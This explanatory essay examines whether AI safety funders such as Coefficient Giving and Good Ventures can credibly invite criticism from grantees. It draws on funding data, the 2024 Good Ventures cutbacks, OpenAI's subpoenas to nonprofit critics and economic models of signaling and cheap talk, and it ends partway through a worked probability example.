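# Whether AI safety grantmakers' invitations to criticize them are credible

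## Funders' invitations to criticize them, and why grantees hesitate

AI safety grantmakers are foundations, donor advisers and pooled funds that pay for work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They fund technical research, policy proposals, training programs and the salaries of people who do this work full time. Several have said publicly that they welcome disagreement, including from their grantees. Some grantees doubt this, or don't want to risk their income to find out. There are few funders, and one of them is very large, so a grantee who wrongly trusts the invitation may have no other funder to turn to.

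### Who pays for AI safety work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Good Ventures, still its main donor, therefore provided roughly 80% of the money.

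AI is a fast-growing part of the total. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, put commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone came to $352 million. In May, staff recruiting for the AI teams had expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures during the year, plus more from other donors they advise.

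The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on the advice of temporary evaluators it calls recommenders. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of that year's twelve recommenders. The other three chose to stay anonymous, so applicants could not know everyone who would read their applications. The fund set aside $10–20 million for the main track of its 2026 round and assigned six recommenders to it.

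Individuals and brand-new projects have often gone for funding to the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations within EA Funds, which is part of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their resources). Since 2017 the fund has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. It is now closing. Its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back, and that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, another small option, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

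The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main sources side by side but warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
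| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |

The $400 million is higher than Oehlsen's $351 million because the compilers counted published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, which do not match her categories exactly. On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 74 percent of the listed money in 2025 and would supply about 56 percent in 2026. This decline should reassure nervous grantees less than it seems to. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in a company whose conduct many AI safety groups exist to scrutinize. Lightcone Commons is new, but its first funders include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The biggest grantees are also too large for the smaller funders to support. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research,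 a technical laboratory, which is more per year than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to all its grantees combined.

### How a grant is decided and renewed

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves rather than waiting for applications, so a person can miss out on a grant without learning that they were considered for one. The funder's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. First, the staff member responsible for the grant, called the investigator, has an initial conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months gathering information, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then makes the case to a manager and senior leadership, who decide whether to approve the grant conditionally. The recommendation next goes to Good Ventures or another partner for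 legal checks and formal approval. After the partner pays, the investigator may check in, commonly every six months.

Conditional approval is the decisive step, since over 99.5 percent of grants that pass it have been paid, and grantees themselves asked for most of the exceptions. Good Ventures has withdrawn from some areas, which limits what staff can usefully propose to it, but a few employees decide most cases in the areas that remain. Oehlsen wrote that, to speed up grantmaking, she reduced the active sign-offs a typical grant needs to one besides the primary investigator's. Staff approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A critic therefore faces fewer people who could block a grant out of irritation, but there are also fewer colleagues to notice if someone does.

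As a grant nears its end, an eligible grantee goes through a new investigation for renewal, similar to the first but with more attention to progress. Coefficient Giving said in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects that it typically gives a new grantee one to two years of funding and then considers a renewal, possibly a larger one. A renewal can provide most of an organization's future funding. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, won a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four. A grantee thinking about publishing a criticism usually knows by when the same people will review its work again.

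Applicants who are refused learn little about why. Coefficient Giving told applicants to the governance call that it would not give feedback on most first-stage submissions. Oehlsen expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on the most important bets. Delays are also hard to interpret. In the discussion that followed the May recruitment drive, staff explained why an organization they rate highly may still be short of money: it may want other donors, its extra spending may fall below the bar, its need may have arisen too soon after the last grant, or staff may not have had time to look at its file. These explanations are plausible, but a critic would hear the same ones if the criticism were the real reason.

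### What funders have said about disagreement

Open Philanthropy explained the "open" in its name in *What "Open" Means to Us*, an undated page from its earlier years. Its founders had noticed that philanthropists make decisions in private, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn from their work or criticize it. They wanted funders to publish their reasoning, results and mistakes. According to the same page, however, staff would not share a partner's confidential information and had stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organizations.

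Later invitations are more direct. When Open Philanthropy (2024) shared its annual review, Berger asked readers what they thought and gave his Twitter/X handle and an email address for feedback. That November, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy work, responded in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) to rumors about what the organization would and would not fund. He called it "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with the organization, even substantially, and said it had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, some of whom doubted that AI poses such a risk.

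The invitations continued in 2026. The governance call, which closed on January 25, told applicants to expect many strong candidates to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most of the AI staff. In his March letter, Berger warned his own organization against the habit of "thinking we have all the answers" and treating grantees almost as subcontractors. In August, EA Funds promised that the Transformative AI Fund would publish regular reports, quarterly at first, on what it funds and why. It described the reports as a place for "feedback and dialogue" with donors and grantees, and asked readers to judge the fund by them and not by its launch announcement.

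Muehlhauser and the governance call welcomed disagreement about AI, but a person can think that AI will arrive in 2060, or that it will never threaten anyone, without criticizing Coefficient Giving. Berger and EA Funds asked for comments on their own work, which is closer to what a worried grantee would want to offer, but neither said whether harsh public comments would affect a grantee's next grant.

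### Why some grantees stay quiet

In January 2023, two months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its large charitable fund, about ten members of the effective altruism movement anonymously published a critique of over 20,000 words. They wrote that most of them held precarious jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They believed that many colleagues agreed with them but kept silent to protect their careers, their access to the movement's spaces and their chance of getting funded again.

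They said the danger depended on the kind of criticism. The movement, they said, handles shallow critiques well when these propose technical adjustments in the insiders' own vocabulary. It reacts badly to deep critiques, which suggest that a basic practice is wrong or that a prominent person has erred. They accepted that prominent funders were sincere in telling applicants to share their real views. But they did not rely on that promise because of which projects got money, how closely grantmakers resembled one another in background and opinion, reports that superiors had softly censored critics, and grantmakers who dismissed research because its authors did not share the movement's values. They also thought that word would spread, so that offending one funder could mean offending all of them. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives this last concern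 some support by acknowledging that many of its team members belong to, or have close personal ties with, organizations and communities that benefit from its grants.

The authors called their evidence contextual, which is fair. It shows why a reasonable person might be afraid to criticize a funder, and that at least ten people were afraid enough to hide their names, but not that any funder had punished a critic.

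A former foundation officer made a similar observation. The officer thought Open Philanthropy was more transparent and welcoming of critique than just about any other philanthropy, but that people were intimidated anyway. In the officer's experience, depending on one funder leaves a grantee exposed if the funder changes direction, and tempts it to cater to that funder and keep criticisms to itself. The officer gave the example of the Regranting Challenge, a competition for other grantmakers through which Open Philanthropy had given $70 million to the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of about $55 billion. The officer allowed that there might have been a good reason for the grant, but said that a gift to one of the richest foundations in the world would normally attract questions. The only criticism of the competition the officer had seen came from another funder, who did not need Open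 Philanthropy's money. This one example is weak evidence, since people may simply not have cared, but the officer's view deserves some weight because the officer rated the funder highly and had no grant to lose.

In 2023 a software engineer at LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, questioned whether this fear is reasonable and expressed surprise at how often people in Berkeley admitted to holding back criticism. The engineer considered eight possible outcomes, based on whether a person publishes a criticism, whether it is accurate, and whether the funder then funds the person's work. The fear concerns only the two in which someone publishes a criticism, accurate or not, and gets no money. The engineer granted that both can happen but argued that people overestimate how likely and how bad they are, and underestimate how much silence harms everyone's understanding.

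The engineer also argued that even in the worst case, grantees should speak and accept the consequences, because pretending to agree with an intolerant funder to get its money would not turn out well. If a funder drops someone over an accurate criticism, others can react only if they can see both the criticism and the loss of funding. The case is less clear when the criticism is inaccurate, because a funder might fairly take it as evidence of bad judgment. The engineer acknowledged having more to fall back on than most, with an earlier career in industry to return to and family and friends who would be glad of the move.

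The eight combinations leave out the comparison a grantee most needs, which is how much less likely funding becomes because of the criticism. A critic who publishes and is then refused never learns whether they would have been funded had they stayed silent, since most applicants get refusals whether or not they have criticized a funder. So the engineer may well be right that people exaggerate the danger, but neither they nor the engineer can check this against their own experience.

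One reader of that post said they had attributed other people's worries to social anxiety until they applied to a central organization committed to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight. The organization rejected them immediately, explaining that an essay they had published showed they did not accept longtermism. The reader didn't resent this and appreciated the honesty, but concluded that the worries were more justified than they had seemed. This is a poor example of punishment, since an organization may reasonably want people who share its aims. But for someone deciding whether to publish such an essay, the effect is much the same as punishment.

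### What the grantee cannot see

A funder knows at least roughly how it treats its critics, but a grantee does not. One funder might judge a critic's next proposal on its merits, while another might quietly mark it down. Both can write that they value disagreement. The second may do so because it sounds good, or because its staff sincerely believe it and have never seen how they react to criticism. A grantee cannot tell the two funders apart from that statement alone.

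Employees face the same difficulty with their managers, and mostly deal with it by watching what the managers do. Nearly all managers say they welcome complaints, whether or not they do, so employees learn little from hearing it. They learn more if a manager promotes someone who thoroughly criticized her favorite plan in front of the board, because a manager who resented criticism would hate to do that and seldom would. Such an act is a *signal*, which means that outsiders can see it and infer from it something they can't see. A funder that welcomes criticism also has reason to look for a signal, because as long as grantees can't distinguish it from a funder that resents criticism, the cautious ones will withhold their criticisms from both, and it won't get the advice it asked for.

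## What tolerance of criticism means, and whose tolerance is in question

A funder tolerates criticism if the criticism doesn't change what the critic receives from it. A tolerant funder can still dislike a critic, respond in public and turn down the critic's next proposal, as long as the criticism isn't the reason for the rejection. Politeness is not enough to make a funder tolerant, since it can be polite to its critics and quietly stop funding them because of what they said.

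### Tolerance and retaliation

A *tolerant funder* is one whose funding decisions do not worsen because a grantee criticized it, the quality and fit of the work being equal. To apply this, imagine two copies of one grantee who send the funder the same proposal on the same day. One has published a criticism of the funder, and the other has kept the same opinion to herself. The funder is tolerant if

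P(grant | criticism) ≥ P(grant | silence)

where each P is the probability that the copy in question gets the money. A funder can meet this condition while refusing both copies, or while its staff grumble about the one who published.

*Retaliation* is a loss of money, access or standing caused by the criticism itself, not by the merits or fit of the critic's work. Access includes meetings with staff, invitations to conferences and early word of new programs. Standing is a person's reputation among other funders and colleagues. Retaliation can be unintentional. If a program officer, the employee who investigates grants, has come to find a critic tiresome and so reads her proposal less generously, he is retaliating, even if he would sincerely deny it.

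An intolerant funder may never retaliate if its grantees are too frightened to criticize it. A history without retaliation is therefore reassuring only if the funder has had critics it could have punished.

### Bad arguments, poor fit and lost access

Suppose a policy researcher publishes an essay accusing her funder of neglecting a promising area, and the essay rests on a misread spreadsheet. The program officer honestly concludes that she is less careful than he thought and scores her next proposal lower. This is fair if he would have drawn the same conclusion from the same mistake in an essay about someone else. Say the same mistake in an essay on chip exports would have cut her chance of renewal from 60 to 55 percent, but the essay about the funder cut it to 40. Then five points of the drop reflect her carelessness, and the other 15 are retaliation. The officer should also consider what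 work he is funding, because careless reasoning matters much more in someone paid to write policy analysis than in someone paid to run a computing cluster.

Funders are badly placed to make this comparison because their staff know the details of every grant. They will catch errors in an essay about their own decisions that they would miss in one about chip exports, so they can penalize the critic for mistakes that other grantees make just as often. A funder worried about this could ask an outsider to judge the essay.

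The applicant rejected by a longtermist organization, mentioned in the previous section, is harder to classify. The organization cited the applicant's published essay, so in one sense the essay caused the rejection. But the organization would presumably have rejected them just as quickly if they had said the same thing in an interview. If so, the reason was poor fit, and the essay was only how the organization found out. It would have been retaliation if the organization had been willing to accept a skeptic who hadn't published and objected only to one who had. Effective altruism's handbook featured the essay as its critical piece on longtermism. That is consistent with the rejection, since people can think an argument is worth reading and still not want its author for work that assumes the argument is wrong.

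But a funder could use fit as an easy excuse to turn away every critic, while remaining nominally tolerant, by counting loyalty to its leaders as part of fit. To prevent this, fit has to be judged by what the job requires. Someone who doubts that the far future matters much is a poor choice to set a longtermist organization's priorities but could run its payroll well. A requirement is also more believable if the funder published it before the criticism appeared.

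A funder can retaliate against a critic without changing her grant. Her program officer might stop returning her calls and leave her off the list for an annual retreat. The funder still counts as tolerant at this point, because no funding decision has worsened. But her funding is unlikely to stay unaffected, because someone out of touch with a funder's staff is less likely to hear what they want next. Her next proposal may then really be weaker, and the officer can truthfully reject it on its merits. That rejection counts as intolerance only if "quality" means the quality her work would have had if the funder had kept treating her as before.

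A grantmaker's staff can have good reasons to withdraw a critic's access. If a critic published notes from a confidential meeting, staff would be right to stop inviting her, provided they would do the same to someone who leaked flattering notes.

### What the criticism is aimed at

Suppose a researcher publishes four essays. In the first she argues that her funder paid too much for a conference venue, and in the second that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the third she argues that the billionaire behind the funder has too much power over the field, and in the fourth that an AI company where the funder's leaders have money or family has broken its safety promises. She has criticized a decision, a worldview, a donor and an allied company, and different people have reason to resent each essay. The one about the venue embarrasses whoever approved the grant, while the one about catastrophe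 doesn't embarrass anyone in particular.

Funders' public statements about criticism mostly concern differences in worldview. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, went further than saying that Open Philanthropy funds people who disagree with it. He wrote that those who expect any superintelligence to kill everyone should argue so "loudly and repeatedly", although he is less certain himself. This was generous but required little sacrifice, because he also thinks that a lack of political will is the main obstacle to reducing the risk, and such warnings might help build that will.

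Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, replied to Muehlhauser's post about grantees' disagreements. He agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. He guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could greatly affect whether Open Philanthropy succeeded in getting a grant paid. He thought that criticizing Open Philanthropy itself also lowered the chance of getting Good Ventures' money, but by much less. He gave no example of a grant lost in this way, but his account is coherent, since a funder can tolerate criticism of its own decisions and still be sensitive to criticism of its donor.

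Other combinations are just as possible. The longtermist organization was strict about worldview and may have been easygoing about everything else. Ties to companies are a separate matter. When 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, interviewed Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky in 2023, it disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic, an AI developer, and that Open Philanthropy was the charity's biggest supporter. Karnofsky has since left Open Philanthropy. Staff and grantees did criticize AI companies in public, and Muehlhauser circulated examples. Those examples are relevant to how Open Philanthropy treats the October essay but not the July one.

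### How Good Ventures withdrew from several areas

An Open Philanthropy grantee dealt mostly with a program officer and might never meet the donor, usually Good Ventures. Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Habryka recalled that Good Ventures used to accept virtually all of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so people got used to speaking of the two as one funder.

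In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term. It said that rapid expansion had stretched it too thin, and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more "bought in" on and had the energy to engage with. It apologized to the affected grantees and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

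In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) told effective altruists on June 14 that his program staff would now face more constraints on what they could fund, and that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. As an example of what Good Ventures would not support, he named research into whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which his staff had wanted to explore. He did not give a full list, so readers assembled one from what grantees had heard. It included work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

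Habryka's own organization, Lightcone, was among those affected. Based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he thought Good Ventures had done something closer to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" than to cutting its number of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, but apparently not in a way that Good Ventures would fund.

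Moskovitz replied at length in the discussion that followed. He said he had first tried to decide case by case, but his impressions when a grant was made did not predict later trouble well enough. He could not know every grantee, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it. He therefore cut whole areas, choosing those where he had little conviction and expected the most pain.

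Many readers took "pain" to mean bad publicity, and Moskovitz objected. He had at first agreed with a guess by Habryka that he was avoiding things that would hurt his and Tuna's reputations or were "weird" in some other harmful way. When readers remembered only the part about reputation, he withdrew his agreement and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He wrote that money was less scarce for him than energy, attention, political influence and tolerance for stress. His example was insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time and remained unconvinced deserved attention that could go to chickens, cows or pigs.

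Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported, even indirectly. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, through work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many locals blamed him for backing Boudin, and a public clarification barely helped. He concluded from such episodes that he couldn't divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". Reputation was clearly one of his reasons, but he also had doubts about some of the work and didn't want to pay for things he found objectionable.

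The pattern of cuts fits a donor dropping work he didn't want to defend better than it fits retaliation. Habryka had criticized Open Philanthropy for years and his organization lost funding, which looks suspicious, but people working on shrimp and digital minds lost funding too, and they weren't known for attacking Moskovitz. A nervous grantee still has something to worry about, because if a donor avoids grants that bring stress, a grantee who publicly embarrasses him becomes more stressful to fund. Moskovitz said that he was worn down partly by effective altruists arguing over where he had drawn the lines, and that he would explain less in future as a result. He also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

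### Whether a program officer can speak for a donor

Habryka developed his account in April 2025 on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely constrained Open Philanthropy. He said it was no longer enough for a good project to carry little reputational risk unless the low risk was also *obvious*, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone to record a separate episode but supplied a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka and the hosts were unhappy that the episode was so one-sided.

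Habryka had lost funding and believed that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together did more harm than good, which is reason to discount his account somewhat. But Moskovitz's own comments support part of it. He had said that he drew broad lines because he lacked the time to look into individual grantees. If Habryka is also right that staff seldom got to argue for exceptions, a critic could lose a grant without anyone having resented the criticism. Even if Moskovitz was willing to fund a particular critic, an officer who wasn't sure of that and had few chances to ask him might use those chances for an easier case.

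A grant goes through only if the officer recommends it, the organization approves it and the donor then pays. Suppose that for a strong proposal the probabilities of these steps are 80, 90 and 99 percent, which multiply to about 71 percent. If only the donor holds the criticism against the grantee, and is half as likely to pay, the overall chance drops to about 36 percent, even though the officer and her superiors have treated the critic fairly.

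An officer would soon learn to expect such refusals and stop proposing the grants, so the donor would appear to refuse almost nothing. Almost every grant that passes Coefficient Giving's conditional approval does get paid, but this could be either because the donor is easy to please or because staff avoid proposing grants the donor would refuse.

Muehlhauser's 2024 post shows how an officer can be honest and still leave out what a grantee needs to know. He was correcting several rumors, including one that Open Philanthropy avoided right-of-center policy work. When a reader asked whether to infer anything from his not mentioning Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy, that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and that good proposals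 were scarcer than money. Habryka thought most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no such reluctance.

An officer's sincere invitation therefore can't bind a donor. She can promise to read a critic's proposal fairly, to recommend it if it's good enough and perhaps to tell the critic who turned it down, but she can't promise that the donor will fund it. Moskovitz offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less, but he was explicit that he wanted to keep control over his own grants.

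Having more donors helps because the officer can take a critic's proposal to another one. Habryka estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures still provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly for his own team, and Berger's later figures imply roughly 80 percent for 2025. Habryka also said that other donors were harder to persuade and rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. He doubted that staff advising a new donor would stop thinking about how a grant might affect Moskovitz.

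Good Ventures has since reopened some of the areas it closed. According to an October 1, 2025 update to Berger's announcement, it would again consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and some work on long-run strategy, case by case for the time being. The update described the change as less important because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors. Grantees can take some comfort in the change, but the donor again decided what the limits would be.

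### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI gives it a strong reason to care what people write about the company. OpenAI also presents itself and the Foundation together. In January 2026, a judge sent Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure to a jury trial. OpenAI called the suit baseless and, in the same statement, described the Foundation as one of the "best resourced nonprofits ever" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

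During that lawsuit, in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A sheriff's deputy served one of the subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the three-person policy group Encode, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. According to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, the subpoena demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a state bill requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Encode had worked on the bill, which California was still debating.

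Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received similar demands. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI wanted to know who funded his group, when and how much, and asked for its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would have been happy to answer a question about Musk's money, and that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

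Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone and called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, and that Musk could in theory be backing them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

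These reasons explain why OpenAI would ask about Musk's money, but they don't explain as well why it would request everything a group has written about SB 53. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he found it hard to see how the funding question was relevant to the case at all, and that responding would be expensive. The court also had doubts about how much OpenAI was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta had played in it, ruling that they must wait.

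None of the groups is reported to have lost a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety that year. But they did suffer other losses. Johnston could not get legal insurance, and at least one insurer cited the dispute. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but Calvin said it would otherwise have spent thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Whether the subpoenas were retaliation depends on whether OpenAI would have sent them to groups that had the same possible links to Musk but had kept quiet. It might have subpoenaed Encode anyway, which had joined in the lawsuit. Kwon's explanation makes this doubtful for the others, since their opposition to the restructuring was much of the reason for suspecting a link. If his explanation is right, their criticism led to the subpoenas, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to punish them for it.

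Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". His dissent shows that a company can employ people who sincerely welcome criticism while its lawyers subpoena critics. A program officer at the OpenAI Foundation could be just as sincere in inviting a grantee to criticize OpenAI, but would presumably have no more say than Achiam over whom the company subpoenas.

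## When an invitation to criticize is cheap talk

For decades, economists and political scientists have studied how people can judge others' claims about themselves, mostly in hiring and diplomacy. Their models explain why grantees learn so little from a funder's invitation to criticize it, and when they can reasonably believe the invitation anyway.

### Why an expensive act may tell grantees nothing

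In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell more productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In his numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer can't see which are which, but it can see how much education each has. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much.

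Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a person's pay by 1. If the required level is 1.5, reaching it costs the less productive applicants 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75, so only the more productive ones do it. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants correctly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful. Everyone would reach a level of 0.5, and nobody would reach a level of 3.

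Spence's "critical assumption" is that a signal such as education distinguishes people only if it costs less for those who have more of the quality in question. He counted psychic costs as well as money and time. A funder's act is likewise evidence of tolerance for criticism only if it would cost an intolerant funder more. An intolerant funder could spend $500,000 on a conference about openness in philanthropy as easily as a tolerant one, and enjoy it just as much. A short public note thanking a named grantee for exposing a blunder costs no money, but a funder whose leaders hate embarrassment would find it hard to write. On Spence's account, the note can therefore be better evidence than the conference.

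How much a funder will pay for criticism also depends on what it expects to gain. A tolerant funder that uses criticism to improve its grants might pay $500,000 to get more of it, while an intolerant one that only wants a good reputation might refuse. But a funder with a bad reputation might pay more than anyone else to repair it, so it is hard for grantees to tell whether a large payment shows tolerance unless they know what the funder hoped to get in return.

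Spence assumed that job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, so signaling costs have to keep their signals honest instead. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, makes grants all the time and expects to continue for years. Its reputation would suffer if people regularly got into trouble for accepting its invitations to criticize, which is a reason to trust those invitations more than a one-time donor's. But this holds only if others can tell when a critic has gotten into trouble, and they usually can't, so a funder could keep a good reputation for longer than it deserves.

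### When words are enough

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be verified. They think economists are wrong to dismiss all such messages as worthless. In their example, a company called Rayco wants to give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, depending on her ability, which only she knows. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

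Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. "We don't punish our critics" doesn't seem self-signaling. A tolerant funder wants grantees to believe it, but an intolerant funder probably does too, because grantees and donors will think better of a funder they believe is tolerant.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the more grantees believe an intolerant funder's invitation, the more criticism that funder has to read. If that burden were enough to deter intolerant funders, only tolerant ones would issue invitations, and grantees could trust them. But when grantees are already wary, few of them respond, so an intolerant funder can issue the invitation and receive little criticism. Their wariness therefore keeps the invitation uninformative, even when the funder is sincere.

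Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality, though they don't prove that talk must fail. If the listener ignores the speaker, the speaker might as well babble, which makes the listener right to ignore them. They consider this absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

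Most funders and grantees are probably somewhere between Sally's two cases, with some interests in common and some in conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) models such a situation, in which an informed sender advises a receiver who then makes a decision that affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. In the most informative case, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

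A simple example shows why the sender is vague. Suppose funders range evenly from 0 to 10 in tolerance, and each wants grantees to think it is 1 point more tolerant than it is. Grantees couldn't believe exact scores, because a funder at 5 would claim to be a 6 and, once grantees learned to subtract a point, a 7. But two vaguer messages can be believable. Suppose funders below 3 write only that they are happy to answer questions, and the others write that they welcome criticism. Grantees guess the middle of each range, which is 1.5 for the first message and 6.5 for the second. A funder at 2 wants to be seen as a 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so it sends the first message. A funder at 5 wants to be seen as a 6, so it sends the second.

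If each funder wanted to look 2.5 points more tolerant than it was, even the least tolerant would send the warmer message, and grantees would learn nothing from it. With a smaller exaggeration, "we welcome criticism" rules out the least tolerant funders. But a grantee who is about to publish something embarrassing to her funder needs to know whether it is a 4 or a 9, and she can't learn that from the message.

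### Paying now and paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or commitment more believable. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance because voters would be angry. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that real leaders don't always behave as the model predicts.

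A funder sinks costs when it pays a critic's salary today. It ties its hands when it publicly promises not to retaliate and ensures that breaking the promise would cause a scandal. Tying its hands is attractive to a tolerant funder because it never expects to face that scandal. An intolerant funder expects to face it only if somebody would catch it retaliating, so a promise that nobody can check is still cheap talk.

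*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more methods. *Installment costs* must be paid later, whether or not anyone tests the signaler. For example, a funder might commit to employing an independent complaints officer for five years. *Reducible costs* are paid now, but the signaler can recover some of them by keeping its word. A funder might deposit $1 million with an outside body that returns the money if it finds no retaliation.

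Quek also ran experiments on how believable people found signals with no cost, a low cost and a high cost. For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, high-cost signals were more believable than free ones, but low-cost signals were not. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The results for the first three types are compatible with Spence, because a cost too low to deter bluffers doesn't distinguish them from honest signalers, as with the education requirement of 0.5. Quek was studying signals between states, and grantees may judge funders differently, but the results give a funder some reason to doubt that a token gesture will make its invitation more believable.

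### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A grantee thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her funder is tolerant. She also thinks that 95 percent of tolerant funders invite criticism, and so do 90 percent of intolerant ones. When her funder issues an invitation, she should revise her belief as follows:

P(tolerant | invitation) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 0.61

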